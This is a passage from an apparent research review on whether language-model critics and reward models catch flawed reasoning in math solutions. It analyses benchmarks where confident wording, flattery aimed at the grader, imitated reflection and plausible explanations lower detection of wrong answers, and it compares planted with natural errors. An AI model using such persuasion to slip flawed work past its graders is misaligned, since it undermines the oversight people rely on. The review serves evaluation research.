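These results show that the answer affects the verdict, but not that a correct answer had kept the model from noticing the flaw. A solution with a wrong answer deserves rejection anyway, so a careful critic would change its verdict too. In one example, GPT-oss-20B passed a circular solution to an algebra problem. After patching, it rejected the solution because a coefficient was 22 when it should have been 21. A rise in rejections that name the original flaw would be stronger evidence. Qwen3-4B continued to pass about half of these solutions even when the text plainly gave a wrong answer.

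### An audit of CoT-Pass@k

A critic that mostly checks answers can make an evaluation look stricter than it is. Researchers often report Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem reaches the correct answer. Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter version, CoT-Pass@k, which counts a correct answer only if a critic approves the reasoning behind it. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested whether critics can judge that reasoning.

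They collected 720 solutions with correct answers from two small Qwen3.5 reasoning models. The problems were in English, Turkish and Portuguese and came from mathematics competitions and school exams. A program made four altered copies of each solution. Three critics judged every version three times in thinking mode, and the majority verdict counted. One of them, R1-distill, is the 8-billion-parameter critic that Wen and colleagues used. The table shows how many solutions each critic accepted.

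| Version | What the program changed | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| Changed number | One number near the middle of the chain | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Cut short | The last quarter of the reasoning, deleted | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Wrong answer | Only the final answer | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Consistent wrong answer | The final answer and every earlier occurrence of it | 25% | 54% | 62% |

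Changing a number in the middle of a solution had no measurable effect on acceptance. All three critics accepted the altered solutions at least as often as the originals, so their net discrimination was zero or slightly negative. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 points, although it left a visible break. Changing the final answer lowered acceptance by 75 points for V4-Flash and 64 for Qwen3.6.

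The last two rows are the most informative about how the critics work. The consistent version has the same wrong final answer but contains more errors, because the wrong value also replaces the right one inside the reasoning. A critic that checked the mathematics would reject this version at least as often as the one with only the final answer changed, and a critic that only compared the final answer with its own would treat the two alike. But V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 both accepted the consistent version more often, Qwen3.6 by 20 points. They must therefore have rejected some wrong answers because the last line disagreed with the lines above it, which they could notice without doing any mathematics.

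Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that agreement between the chain and the answer is the main influence on both critics' verdicts. That seems too strong for V4-Flash, which still rejected 75% of the consistent versions. It must have worked out the correct answer in many cases, or detected false calculations that the replacement created. Qwen3.6 was also more likely to accept a consistent wrong answer when it was plausible, accepting 71% of those within 1% of the correct value and 26% of those more than double the correct value.

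R1-distill accepted the consistent version less often, as a critic that checked the mathematics would. But it also accepted 71% of the solutions with only the final answer changed, and its verdicts disagreed on 22% of the originals that received three, so it is not a careful checker.

The audit also found signs that critics respond to reasoning. Among solutions that ended in the correct answer, Qwen3.6 approved 94.8% of those from current models but only 61.6% of those from the older Qwen2.5 family. A critic that looked only at the final answer would have approved nearly all of them. Without human labels, it is unclear how many of the rejections were justified. Critics may notice the cruder flaws in weak models' solutions but still miss a single changed number.

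These approval rates largely determine how far CoT-Pass@k falls below Pass@k. With 64 attempts per problem, the gap averaged 19.7 points for the older models and 4.1 for the current ones. The small gap for current models could mean that they reason well or that the critic misses their flaws, and the metric doesn't show which.

Small models also tend to adopt a stated answer when they aren't acting as critics. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models a question and a finished chain of reasoning, then asked for the answer. Qwen3-8B answered correctly 98.7% of the time when the steps were wrong but the last line gave the correct answer, and only 35.3% of the time when the steps were right but the last line was wrong. The tendency seems weaker in larger models. Mistral-7B followed the wrong last line 98% of the time, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) 30% and Qwen2.5-32B 1%, though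 Mistral was given a stronger version of the line. This may help explain R1-distill's leniency, but it doesn't explain the failures of GPT 5 or GPT 6 Astra, which reject wrong answers easily.

### Are these flaws really errors?

The changed numbers in the audit may be too minor to count as errors. On the competition problems, the median chain was between 12,000 and 24,000 tokens long. If one number changes but later steps use the original value, a critic can reasonably treat the change as a typo. Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether the changed numbers affected later steps. They reply that leniency about typos can't explain why two critics preferred the consistent wrong answer. That is true, but those solutions have wrong answers, so they don't show how critics treat a bad step in a solution with a correct answer. The Portuguese school exams provide better evidence against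 the typo explanation. Their median solution was 3,700 tokens long, and changing a number still moved acceptance by no more than four points. The prompt also told critics to look for calculation errors even when the final answer was correct.

Mittal and Arike's results seem to conflict with this. Critics flagged about nine in ten of their altered chains, even though those chains also kept the correct final answer. But these critics never saw the problem, so they couldn't solve it and compare answers. If answer confirmation is real, hiding the problem should help critics notice flaws, and the difference in results is consistent with that effect. However, the chains were also far shorter, and the critics flagged roughly half of the unaltered ones too. A fair test would give the same critics the same chains with and without the problem.

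Passing a solution with a skipped step can be defensible too. Madiraju deleted a required step from worked solutions and asked the same four open models whether the answer followed. They passed 78% to 99% of the solutions. Madiraju points out that a reader can often infer the missing step, and that the models weren't asked whether the solution showed every step. One model called nearly everything valid. The largest, Gemma-4-26B, was more selective but rarely objected to a missing step. It flagged 29.3% of solutions that contained an invented fact, 4.7% of those with a deleted step and 2.0% of the intact ones.

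Whether a gap is an error depends on the task. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to prove a conclusion from numbered rules and facts. In one puzzle, rule 5 states that "operational" and "dispensers" together imply "controlled". The model QwQ-32B derived "controlled" from "operational" and "dispensers" without citing the rule. Prover9, a formal theorem prover, rejected the step because nothing the model had cited linked the facts to the conclusion. The language models that judged the same step accepted it. Wu and colleagues call this gap-filling, where the judge supplies the missing rule and credits the solution with it. The task was to identify which premises prove the conclusion, so leaving one out was an error, even though the conclusion was true and a reader might not mind the gap in ordinary mathematics. Over a larger sample of steps, the best language-model judge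 agreed with human experts 87% of the time, compared with 99% for a method that combined a language model with Prover9.

The instructions in VAIR are less clear. The rubric lists "logical leaps" as a significant error, but none of the six graded examples shows a skipped step, so a critic may not know how much skipping is too much. Unclear instructions explain less of the open models' failures. They were instructed to mark a solution with any logical gap as incorrect even if its final answer is right, and Qwen3-235B still caught only 37.5% of the missing steps.

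Some of the circular solutions are also debatable. In one problem, a collection of 60 vehicles has twice as many cars as trucks, and the solution says in pompous language that there must be 20 trucks. GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with the equation t + 2t = 60. Sun and colleagues count this as an invented justification because the student never wrote the equation. But the solution describes 20 as the number that, when doubled to represent the cars, completes the set of 60. That is close to the equation in words, and a lenient teacher might accept it.

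People also had trouble with missing steps, where their accuracy was close to chance. If a quarter of the VAIR solutions they graded had this flaw, they must have caught about 83% of the others, slightly better than they did on solutions with wrong answers. Missing steps may therefore account for the whole human gap, but they don't account for the models' gap. GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B caught fewer than a quarter of the shuffled solutions, and the open models in the table overlooked 27% to 37% of the missing premises, which are clear errors because the solution relies on a number the problem never gives.

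## Persuasive and confident wording of wrong steps

If a critic caught the ordinary slip in the coat problem but missed the persuasive one, either the added reason or the word "clearly" could be to blame. Researchers have tested four kinds of wording that might hide an error:

| Kind of wording | What it adds to a wrong step or answer |
|---|---|
| Confident tone | Words such as "clearly" that express certainty |
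| Rhetorical appeal | A remark aimed at the grader, such as flattery |
| Imitated reflection | Phrases such as "let me think" that suggest careful thought |
| Plausible explanation | Reasons for believing the wrong answer |

Most of these experiments keep the error fixed and change only the words around it. Plausible explanations lower detection much more than confident words or flattery do, but they lower false alarms almost as much as they lower detection. Many of the critics were ordinary language models, or reasoning models with their reasoning turned down or off, so the results are weaker evidence about the strongest critics.

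### Confident tone

The clearest evidence that tone matters comes from the study of 800 human readers described earlier, in which Park and colleagues varied the words expressing certainty or doubt in each chain of reasoning. Readers flagged fewer chains when the wording was confident than when it was neutral, and slightly more (50.4%) when it was hedged. Tone seems to have affected how closely readers checked the reasoning, and the effect was largest for missing premises. Tone barely changed how much they agreed with the conclusion or trusted the model.

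However, the rates for the three tones appear to pool flawed chains with sound ones, since they average about 46%, close to the 48% average across the sound chains and the three flawed kinds. Some of the drop under a confident tone could therefore come from fewer false alarms. The pooled rates don't show whether readers got worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound or became more reluctant to object.

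Park and colleagues also gave the chains to six vision-language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They report these results by type of error but not by tone, so the study doesn't show whether confident wording affects model critics. The models overlooked the same kinds of errors as people did, catching 70% to 94% of contradictions and 50% to 88% of invented details, but only 30% to 68% of missing premises. Asking again didn't help much. When the researchers asked five times about each chain in a smaller set, 58% of the missing premises went undetected every time.

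Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, tested how tone affects the scores that process reward models give. They collected 4,687 solutions to math problems, roughly half with a planted error in the middle, and added phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition". They then measured the correlation between each model's scores and correctness, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, and counted the solutions whose scores rose by more than 10%. For comparison, they padded solutions with redundant steps or reordered the steps where the logic allowed it.

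| Process reward model | Original correlation | Drop with confident phrases | Scores raised by over 10% | Larger drop from padding or reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.011 | 6.5% | 0.152 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.015 | 13.9% | 0.089 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 0.020 | 9.5% | 0.115 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.010 | 8.1% | 0.093 |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 0.100 | 0.002 | 2.8% | none |

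Confident phrases had little effect. If they had mainly raised the scores of wrong solutions, the correlation would have dropped much further. Shihab and colleagues conclude that such phrases distort the scores, but their control weakens that conclusion. Neutral filler lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by 0.012, about as much as the confident phrases did, so the small effect on that model may come from adding any text at all. Its average score fell slightly, so lower scores on some solutions must have offset the higher scores on others.

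There is less evidence for reasoning models, but it suggests the same thing. In the *PRMBENCH* results given earlier, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 both caught false statements written in a confident tone slightly more often than plain false statements. The two groups contained different errors, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that a confident tone makes mistakes harder for these models to catch.

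### Rhetorical appeals

An explicit claim that the work is correct seems to have a larger effect than a confident tone. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found that a comment declaring a program correct lowered GPT-4o's detection of wrong programs by 9 to 12 points in four programming languages. The comment also lowered the model's false alarms by 5 to 8 points.

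*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of appeals on mathematics. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate errors to problems from six benchmarks, which ranged from grade-school arithmetic to competition and college mathematics. Human annotators checked that the solutions were coherent. Critics then scored each solution's correctness from 0 to 5, with and without a remark that used one of seven persuasion techniques.

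None of the 14 critics was a reasoning model. They ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 mini and included open models from the Qwen and Llama families. The table shows how the appeals changed three critics' scores, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Appeal | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the grader's past judgments | +4.9% | +4.0% | +1.7% |
| Reward for the writer's effort | +2.6% | +2.6% | +1.6% |
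| The grader's identity as a logical evaluator | +4.6% | +1.1% | 0.0% |
| Expert authority | +4.6% | +0.9% | -1.0% |
| Flattery | +0.5% | +0.9% | -1.1% |
| Majority opinion | +0.6% | -0.4% | -4.5% |
| Pity | -1.2% | -1.7% | -1.8% |

In the paper's headline figure, persuasion inflates scores for wrong solutions by up to 8% on average. That figure matches a single result, for GPT-3.5 Turbo on 40 competition problems, where the appeal to consistency raised the average score from 3.88 to 4.19 out of 5. Most of the other effects were much smaller.

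Hwang and colleagues conclude that every critic they tested is vulnerable, but this is hard to support for GPT-4o. Its scores fell in 28 of the 42 combinations of appeal and benchmark, and the average change was −0.7%. They measure the strength of each appeal by averaging only the cases where scores rose, which would give a positive number even if the appeals did nothing. The appeal to consistency is the most likely to have a real effect, because it raised the scores of all three critics in the table.

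The experiment also lacks two useful controls. It includes no correct solutions, so it can't show whether the appeals made critics worse at telling right from wrong or just more lenient overall. It compares each appeal with no added text rather than with a neutral sentence of similar length, and the filler result in *EST-PRM* shows that this control matters when the effects are this small.

The scores given without any persuasive appeal are more worrying. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the wrong solutions between 3.9 and 4.4 out of 5, and GPT-4o gave them between 2.6 and 3.3. Some solutions may have deserved partial credit, but both models were lenient even without persuasion.

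Combining appeals raised scores more. For Qwen2.5-14B, the strongest pair raised scores by 5.8% to 10.6%, depending on the benchmark, while the appeal to consistency alone raised them by 1.6% to 3.4%. Hwang and colleagues also had this model compare two solutions to each of 100 problems, with an appeal added to one solution in each pair. The appeal to consistency raised that solution's win rate from 36% to 42%, and almost all of the increase came from a drop in ties. With only 100 problems, a six-point change could be due to chance.

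Style alone may mislead newer reasoning models less often. They caught most of the circular solutions in VAIR, even though these asserted the answer in confident academic prose.

### Words that imitate reflection

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "wait" and "let me think" while they work on a problem, so they might mistake the same phrases in someone else's text for signs of careful checking. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*. They used a benchmark called THEATER to compare 17 models, including reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, o1 and GPT-5, and ordinary models such as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o.

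The critics in THEATER see a question with two answers and choose the better one. They don't check worked solutions. Four of the eight datasets contain factual questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology. The other four are preference datasets, where the right choice is the response marked as preferred.

In the first set of tests, Wang and colleagues put a short phrase between the two answers to suggest reflection. Accuracy fell by 10% to 15% on the most affected preference datasets and typically by 2% to 9% on the factual ones. The reasoning model o1's accuracy on preference tasks fell from 79% to 65%. Robustness, the share of choices that stayed the same after they added the phrase, was about 10% higher for ordinary models than for reasoning models on both kinds of task.

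The wrong answer always came second in these tests, which makes the results hard to interpret. A phrase such as "on second thought" between two answers usually means that the writer has dropped the first for the second. A critic that reads it this way will move towards the second answer. If the correct answer had come second, the same reaction might have raised accuracy. The tests therefore show that such phrases move critics towards the answer that follows, but not that critics mistake the phrases for good reasoning.

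Another problem is that the robustness measure counts random changes in the models' choices. Wang and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness to their answers, so some choices would change even if the question stayed the same. If reasoning models vary more between runs than ordinary ones, they will look less robust whether or not the phrase affects them.

The second set of tests is better designed. The researchers randomized the order of the answers, then added a fake chain of thought that always supported the wrong one. Reasoning models were more robust than ordinary ones on factual questions but did worse on preference tasks, especially when the fake reasoning imitated second thoughts.

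The factual results are more relevant to critics that check mathematics, because a factual question has a correct answer that the critic can try to work out, and reasoning models are good at that. On a preference task, there may be no error to find, so a critic that changes its mind after reading an argument for the other response may disagree with the dataset's label without accepting a false step.

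Imitated reflection also misled reasoning models less than a short statement in favor of the wrong answer. On preference tasks, the models kept their original choice 40% of the time when given the short statement and 60% of the time when given a longer text full of apparent second thoughts. The reflective style therefore doesn't seem to be what makes fake reasoning effective. Wang and colleagues suggest that reflective text includes self-checks that weaken its misleading claims.

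Wang and colleagues also read some of the chains of thought by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, in which the models repeated phrases from the fake reasoning. The researchers interpret this as a failure to separate outside text from the models' own thinking. The repetition alone is weak evidence, because a careful critic would also repeat a claim to test it. The models also sometimes adopted the flawed steps as part of their own analysis, which is more worrying.

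Training a model to reason doesn't determine how robust it will be. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-32B was about as accurate as the non-reasoning model Qwen2.5-32B, but its robustness was nearly 15 points lower. The best models overall included both GPT-5, a reasoning model, and Qwen2.5-72B, a non-reasoning one.

### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

The best-controlled experiment on wording used questions about images. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 critics an image, such as a medical scan or chart, with a question about it and a proposed answer. Each critic rated the answer as definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones.

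The researchers kept the answers fixed and varied the explanations. For each answer, GPT-5.4 mini wrote a plain justification, a chain of thought and a large set of arguments based on 41 persuasion techniques. One control was an empty explanation, a generic passage about studying the image carefully, with no information about the question or the answer. The other was a chain of thought borrowed from a different question on a similar subject. The table shows the averages for the 14 critics.

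| Explanation shown with the answer | Detection | False alarms | Net discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 19.1 points |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 17.1 points |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | 16.9 points |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | 17.3 points |
| Empty explanation | 45.5% | 25.1% | 20.4 points |
| Explanation of a different question | 74.5% | 54.0% | 20.5 points |

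Cai and colleagues found that a plain justification lowered critics' detection of wrong answers by 12.7 points, and deliberate persuasion lowered it by 12.5. Both also lowered false alarms by 10.7 points. The critics had become more reluctant to object, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones showed no clear change on average.

This matters most to someone who looks only at overall accuracy, which fell by less than 2 points because the critics accepted more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. It also matters when a missed error does more harm than a false alarm, as it often does in oversight. But it may be easier to correct than a real loss of ability, because a developer could in principle make the critic stricter.

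Even firm verdicts sometimes changed. When a critic had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without seeing an explanation, it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time with a plausible explanation, but only 10% of the time with the empty one. The 10% is a rough estimate of how often verdicts change for reasons unrelated to the explanation's content.

The empty explanation raised detection slightly, so critics don't become more lenient just because an answer comes with an explanation or with extra text in an analytical style. This result doesn't fully rule out an effect of good writing, because human raters found the empty text less readable than the plausible explanations (3.2 out of 5, compared with about 4.8).

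Raters gave the borrowed explanation 4.1 for readability, but critics rejected most of the answers that came with it, including more than half of the correct ones. The critics evidently detected that the explanation didn't fit the answer. Readable reasoning therefore isn't enough to get an answer accepted, and the shift most likely occurs because a plausible explanation supports the particular answer.

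More rhetoric did not make this effect larger. Three language models rated how much persuasive rhetoric each of the 41 techniques added, and the ratings did not correlate with how far detection fell. The technique with the most rhetoric lowered detection by 15.2 points and the one with the least by 14.4. This may also explain why Hwang and colleagues found such small effects, since their flawed solutions already contained an argument for the wrong answer and the appeals added only rhetoric.

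### Two exceptions and the role of reasoning

Two recent models rejected more wrong answers when given an explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate rose from 61.5% to between 63.5% and 67.7%, depending on the type of explanation. GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3%.

The two models seem to have resisted for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter with any explanation, even an empty one, so the content seems to have had little effect on it. GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with its net discrimination rising from 5.5 points without an explanation to between 13 and 22 points with a plausible one. This advantage may not be general, because explanations made Luna more lenient on a second dataset, which asked about objects in photographs.

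The experiment hardly tests whether reasoning explains these exceptions, because Cai and colleagues set each critic's reasoning to the lowest level its developer offers. This meant no reasoning for the GPT models, "low" for Gemini 3.1 Pro and "minimal" for the other Gemini models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the critic that responded least to explanations, may therefore also have reasoned the most, but it is only one model. When the researchers asked critics to reason before giving a verdict, explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers.

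Many of the questions were also too hard for the critics, which answered only 52.1% correctly on average on their own. A critic that can't work out the answer has little to rely on except the explanation. A separate test therefore used 70 easier questions, which the critics answered with 93.2% accuracy on average. Persuasive explanations lowered detection on these questions from about 84% to 77%, roughly half the drop in the main test. Knowing the answer helped the critics but didn't fully protect them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every easy question correctly, and its detection rate still fell by about 6 points.

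The effect isn't limited to images. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, gave critics long chains of thought alongside answers to factual questions and math problems. Weak critics often accepted wrong answers accompanied by fluent reasoning. Strong critics partly used the reasoning as evidence, but chains that looked good still misled them. In controlled experiments, a chain's fluency and factual accuracy both influenced the verdicts.

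When a reasoning model can solve a math problem, a persuasive explanation seems unlikely to make it accept a wrong final answer. The reasoning models in the VAIR study caught nearly all the plausible solutions with wrong answers. A persuasive explanation is more likely to mislead a model when the problem is too hard for it, or when the final answer is correct and only the reasoning is wrong. No experiment here tests either case directly by giving a reasoning model at full strength the same wrong step with and without a plausible reason.

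### Warnings in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to warn the critic. Hwang and colleagues told Qwen2.5-14B to ignore attempts at persuasion and grade only the quality of the solution. The warning weakened some appeals, such as appeals to consistency, but not others, such as appeals to the grader's identity. Asking the model to explain its reasoning before grading tended to make the problem worse, because the model often repeated persuasive phrases from the solution in its justification. These tests used only one critic and one benchmark, and the effects were small even without the warning.

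Warnings worked better in THEATER when the critic had a fact to check. Wang and colleagues tried one prompt that warned against common fallacies and another that asked the model to reflect on its own judgment. On chemistry questions, these prompts raised accuracy by 6% to 10% when a reflective phrase was placed between the answers. Reasoning models gained the most, improving by 9% to 10% with the warning. On a preference dataset, the prompts mostly didn't help, and reasoning models lost up to 8%. One likely reason is that a model can check a doubtful chemistry argument by working out the answer itself, but has no comparable way to check a preference.

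Cai and colleagues tested five one-sentence instructions on ten critics. Telling critics to be conservative about accepting an answer worked best, raising the detection of wrong answers by 25% compared with giving them persuasive explanations and no added instruction. Telling them to work out their own answer first raised it by 13%, and warning them that the explanation might bias them had less effect. If these are relative increases, the best instruction would raise a detection rate of 30% to about 37%, still below the 42% that critics averaged without any explanation.

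The two best instructions don't seem to have produced an unusual number of false alarms. Critics still accepted more correct answers than they had without explanations. But the results varied a lot between models. The conservative instruction raised detection by 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B and lowered it by 1 point for InternVL3.5-8B, so a developer would need to test it on the critic they plan to use.

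Hiding the explanation could keep persuasive wording from influencing a critic that judges only final answers, but a critic of worked solutions has to read the explanation to check it.

More specific instructions can help more, but they can also cause more false alarms. Park and colleagues compared three prompts on their flawed chains of moral reasoning:

| What the prompt asked the critic to do | Missing premises detected | False alarms | Net discrimination |
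|---|---|---|---|
| Look for any factual or logical error | 31% | 20% | 11 points |
| Look for three defined types of error | 79% | 20% | 59 points |
| Check especially for a missing premise | 90% | 50% | 40 points |

Defining the types of error in the prompt helped a great deal without increasing false alarms. The prompt that focused on missing premises caught slightly more of these, but it flagged half of the sound chains and caught fewer contradictions and invented details than the prompt with three definitions. Both prompts depend on knowing in advance what kinds of error to expect.

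## Errors planted by researchers compared with errors models make themselves

Researchers planted most of the errors described so far. In ordinary use, most errors a critic encounters are natural, meaning that a model made them while trying to get the answer right. The results for planted errors carry over only if both kinds are about equally hard to catch. The limited evidence suggests that natural errors are harder. In one experiment, the same models caught a much smaller share of natural errors than of planted ones, but the models were very small and had been trained on planted errors. No study seems to have made a fully matched comparison with current reasoning models.

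### Scores on natural errors

Critics' scores on the natural errors in ProcessBench depend heavily on how hard the problems are. The table gives Zheng and colleagues' results for two early reasoning models. "Located" is the share of flawed solutions in which the critic named the first wrong step.

| Source of the problems | o1-mini: located | o1-mini: false alarms | QwQ-32B-Preview: located | QwQ-32B-Preview: false alarms |
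|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 88.9% | 2.1% | 81.6% | 4.7% |
| MATH (competitions) | 83.5% | 4.9% | 78.1% | 20.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 80.2% | 4.4% | 61.4% | 45.4% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 74.8% | 8.3% | 55.7% | 32.0% |

From the easiest set to the hardest, o1-mini's accuracy at locating errors fell by 14 points and QwQ's fell by 26. QwQ's false alarms also rose steeply, although its figures come from majority votes over eight runs.

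The solutions in ProcessBench are short, with five to nine steps on average. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests critics on the much longer chains of thought that reasoning models write. Its benchmark, DeltaBench, has 1,236 chains from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, covering mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The average chain has about 4,400 tokens in 16 sections, and the critic must list every section that contains an error.

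The best critic, GPT-4-turbo, found 57% of the wrong sections, and 37% of its flags were right, for an F1 of 40.8. Reasoning models had no advantage, with DeepSeek-R1 scoring 28.4 and o1-mini 19.9. The critics' scores fell as the chains got longer. Most critics were best at spotting calculation errors and worst at spotting a bad choice of strategy.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent critics on harder material, olympiad-level proofs that language models had written and human experts had graded. The critics saw no reference solution or marking scheme. Averaged over three prompts, net discrimination ranged from 53 points for the open model Qwen3.5-35B to 75 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting.

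On one set of 1,000 proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro at that setting accepted 14% of the flawed proofs, and GPT-5.2 at its high setting accepted 5%. Some of these flawed proofs may have had only small faults, because a score of 6 out of 7 counted as flawed. One prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking brought the share of missed errors close to zero for most models, but partly by making them reject correct proofs. It lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%.

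### Why these scores can't be compared with scores on planted errors

o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench and 19.9 on DeltaBench, though both contain only natural errors. The gap of 68 points must come from other differences, such as the length of the text, the subjects and the scoring. A gap between a planted benchmark and a natural one could have the same causes.

Whether planted or natural errors look harder to catch depends on which benchmarks are compared. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught at least 97.4% of the planted errors in VAIR's wrong-answer controls but only 86% of the flawed olympiad proofs, which makes natural errors look harder. However, o4-mini located 68% of the planted errors in *C²-Faith*, while the older o1-mini located 83.5% of the natural errors in ProcessBench solutions to problems from the same competition dataset, which makes planted errors look harder.

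At least five differences affect such comparisons:

| Difference | Planted errors | Natural errors | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Often in problems that a model solved correctly | More common in problems the model found hard | Planted errors are easier to catch |
| Final answer | Often still correct | Usually wrong | Natural errors are easier to catch |
| Position | Chosen by the researcher, often near the middle | Often in the first few steps | Natural errors are easier to locate, because fewer earlier steps can cause a false alarm |
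| Later steps | May contradict the error | Usually build on the error | Planted errors are easier to catch |
| Author | One model may write the solution and another the error | One model writes everything | Planted errors may stand out, while a critic may share the habits behind a natural one |

These effects don't cancel predictably. The final answer alone could have a large effect, since 1,700 of the 2,221 flawed solutions in ProcessBench end in a wrong answer.

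### What a fair comparison would need

A matched design would compare four versions of a solution to the same problem: a correct one, one with a natural error, one with a planted error, and one with a harmless edit. It could work like this:

1. Sample many solutions to each problem from one model, and have people label the first wrong step in each. Keep the problems for which the model wrote both a correct solution and a flawed one.
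2. Plant an error in the correct solution, of the same type as the natural error and at about the same position.
3. Have the original model continue from the planted error, so that the later steps build on it. Keep the pair only if both flawed solutions have wrong final answers or both have correct ones.
4. Make another copy of the correct solution, and reword the step chosen for the planted error without changing its meaning. This copy shows whether the critic objects to edited text in general.
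5. Have people who don't know which errors were planted check every version, and apply the same rules for discarding solutions.
6. Give all the versions to the same critics with the same prompt. Include the model that wrote the solutions, a model from the same family and an unrelated model.

Suppose a critic judged 200 problems in this design and produced the following results. The numbers are invented for illustration.

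| Version | Solutions flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error | 180 of 200 | 90% |
| Correct, with one step reworded | 30 of 200 | 15% |
| Natural error | 150 of 200 | 75% |
| Correct, unedited | 10 of 200 | 5% |

The critic's detection rate is 15 points higher for planted errors than for natural ones. But its net discrimination is only 5 points higher, at 75 points compared with 70. The other 10 points of the detection gap arise because the critic flags edited solutions more often, whether or not they contain an error.

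The sample would also need to be fairly large. If the verdicts were independent, the 15-point gap in detection would have a margin of error of about 7 points, but the 5-point gap in net discrimination would have a margin of about 9 points and could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin for net discrimination to 4 points would require roughly 1,100 problems.

Two studies approximate parts of this design. One compares the two kinds of error directly but uses very small models. The other tests much stronger reasoning models but combines both kinds of error in its main scores.

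### Small models trained on planted errors

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to teach models to correct themselves by training them on planted errors. The experiments used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and two simple tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. One in five training solutions contained one to four planted errors. Each error was followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step.

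To test a trained model, the researchers cut off a solution right after its first error and had the model continue. They counted the error as recognized if the model wrote the same admission next. The planted errors came from the program that had made the training data, and the natural errors came from a second version of the model, trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognized | Natural errors recognized |
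|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

For multiplication, the planted errors looked much like the natural ones. Wu and colleagues took 100 natural errors from each model and had their program generate 10,000 planted errors for the step where each one occurred. In at least 95% of cases, one of the planted errors was identical to the natural one. So the models had trouble with natural errors even though the program could produce the same wrong steps.

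The likely reason is that the two kinds of error occur at different steps. The program planted errors at random steps, most of which the model could probably have done correctly, whereas natural errors occur at the steps the model gets wrong.

A calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a solution has nine easy steps and one hard step, and a critic catches 95% of errors in easy steps and 50% of errors in the hard one. If a researcher spreads planted errors evenly over the steps, the critic catches about 90% of them. If 80% of natural errors fall on the hard step, the critic catches only 59% of natural errors.

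Matching planted and natural errors on difficulty would show whether natural errors are harder to catch for some other reason, but it would also remove a real difference that matters to anyone using the critic. A good study would report results both with and without matching.

Qwen2.5-Math's attempts to fix the errors fit this explanation. In multiplication, it corrected 99% of the planted errors but only 40% of the natural ones. When a model flagged a mistake but failed to correct it, it almost always repeated the same wrong step.

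However, the models had trained on errors from the same program, which must account for some of the gap. A general reasoning model used as a critic hasn't had that training, so its gap could be much smaller. The largest drop, on Sudoku, is also the hardest to interpret, because multiplication is the only task where Wu and colleagues checked how well their planted errors covered the natural ones. They also didn't count how often the models claimed a mistake after a correct step.

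The result is still a useful warning for developers who train critics on planted errors, since a high score on more errors from the same source may not show how well a critic catches natural ones. Using a language model to plant the errors may not solve the problem. When Wu and colleagues tried this in early experiments, the model often wrote that it was making a mistake or made an implausible one.

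### Formal proofs with both kinds of error

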